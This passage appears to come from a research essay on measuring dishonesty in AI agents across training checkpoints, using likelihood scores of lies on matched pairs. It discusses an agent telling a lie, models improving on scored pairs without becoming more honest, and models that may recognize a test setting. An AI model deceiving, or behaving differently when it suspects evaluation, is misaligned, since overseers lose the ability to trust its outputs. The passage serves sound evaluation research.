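The best argument for keeping likelihood measures is that they take little compute and are sensitive enough to use on every checkpoint of a single model. Suppose the log-odds of the wheat agent's lie rise from −9 to −5 during post-training. If the agent always gives either the lie or the honest reply, the probability of the lie rises from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 150. An evaluator who draws 100 samples per checkpoint would almost certainly see no lies at the start, and about half the time would see none at the end. Scoring a few hundred matched pairs would show the change clearly and takes only two short passes per pair. Comparing checkpoints also holds the tokenizer, wording and model size fixed, which removes most of the distortions that affect comparisons between small and large models.

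The argument against using this score is that post-training can change the other things it depends on. A model that learns to apologize at length will give any short reply less probability, whether the reply is true or false. Training can also change the model's beliefs. As Cooney and colleagues point out, a model that learns to claim the sky is green may come to believe it or may only learn to produce the sentence. The log-odds of the false claim would rise either way, so the evaluator would have to measure the belief again at every checkpoint. Once developers select checkpoints by their scores on known pairs, the model may get better at those pairs without getting more honest.

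Despite these objections, the log-odds can still serve as an alarm. If they rise suddenly on many matched pairs, with no similar rise when the claim is true, the evaluator has good reason to sample a few thousand full replies from that checkpoint, with reasoning traces, and have a judge compare them with what the agent had read. If the log-odds stay flat, the evaluator has learned only that the model has not become more inclined to tell those particular lies in a setting it may recognize as a test.
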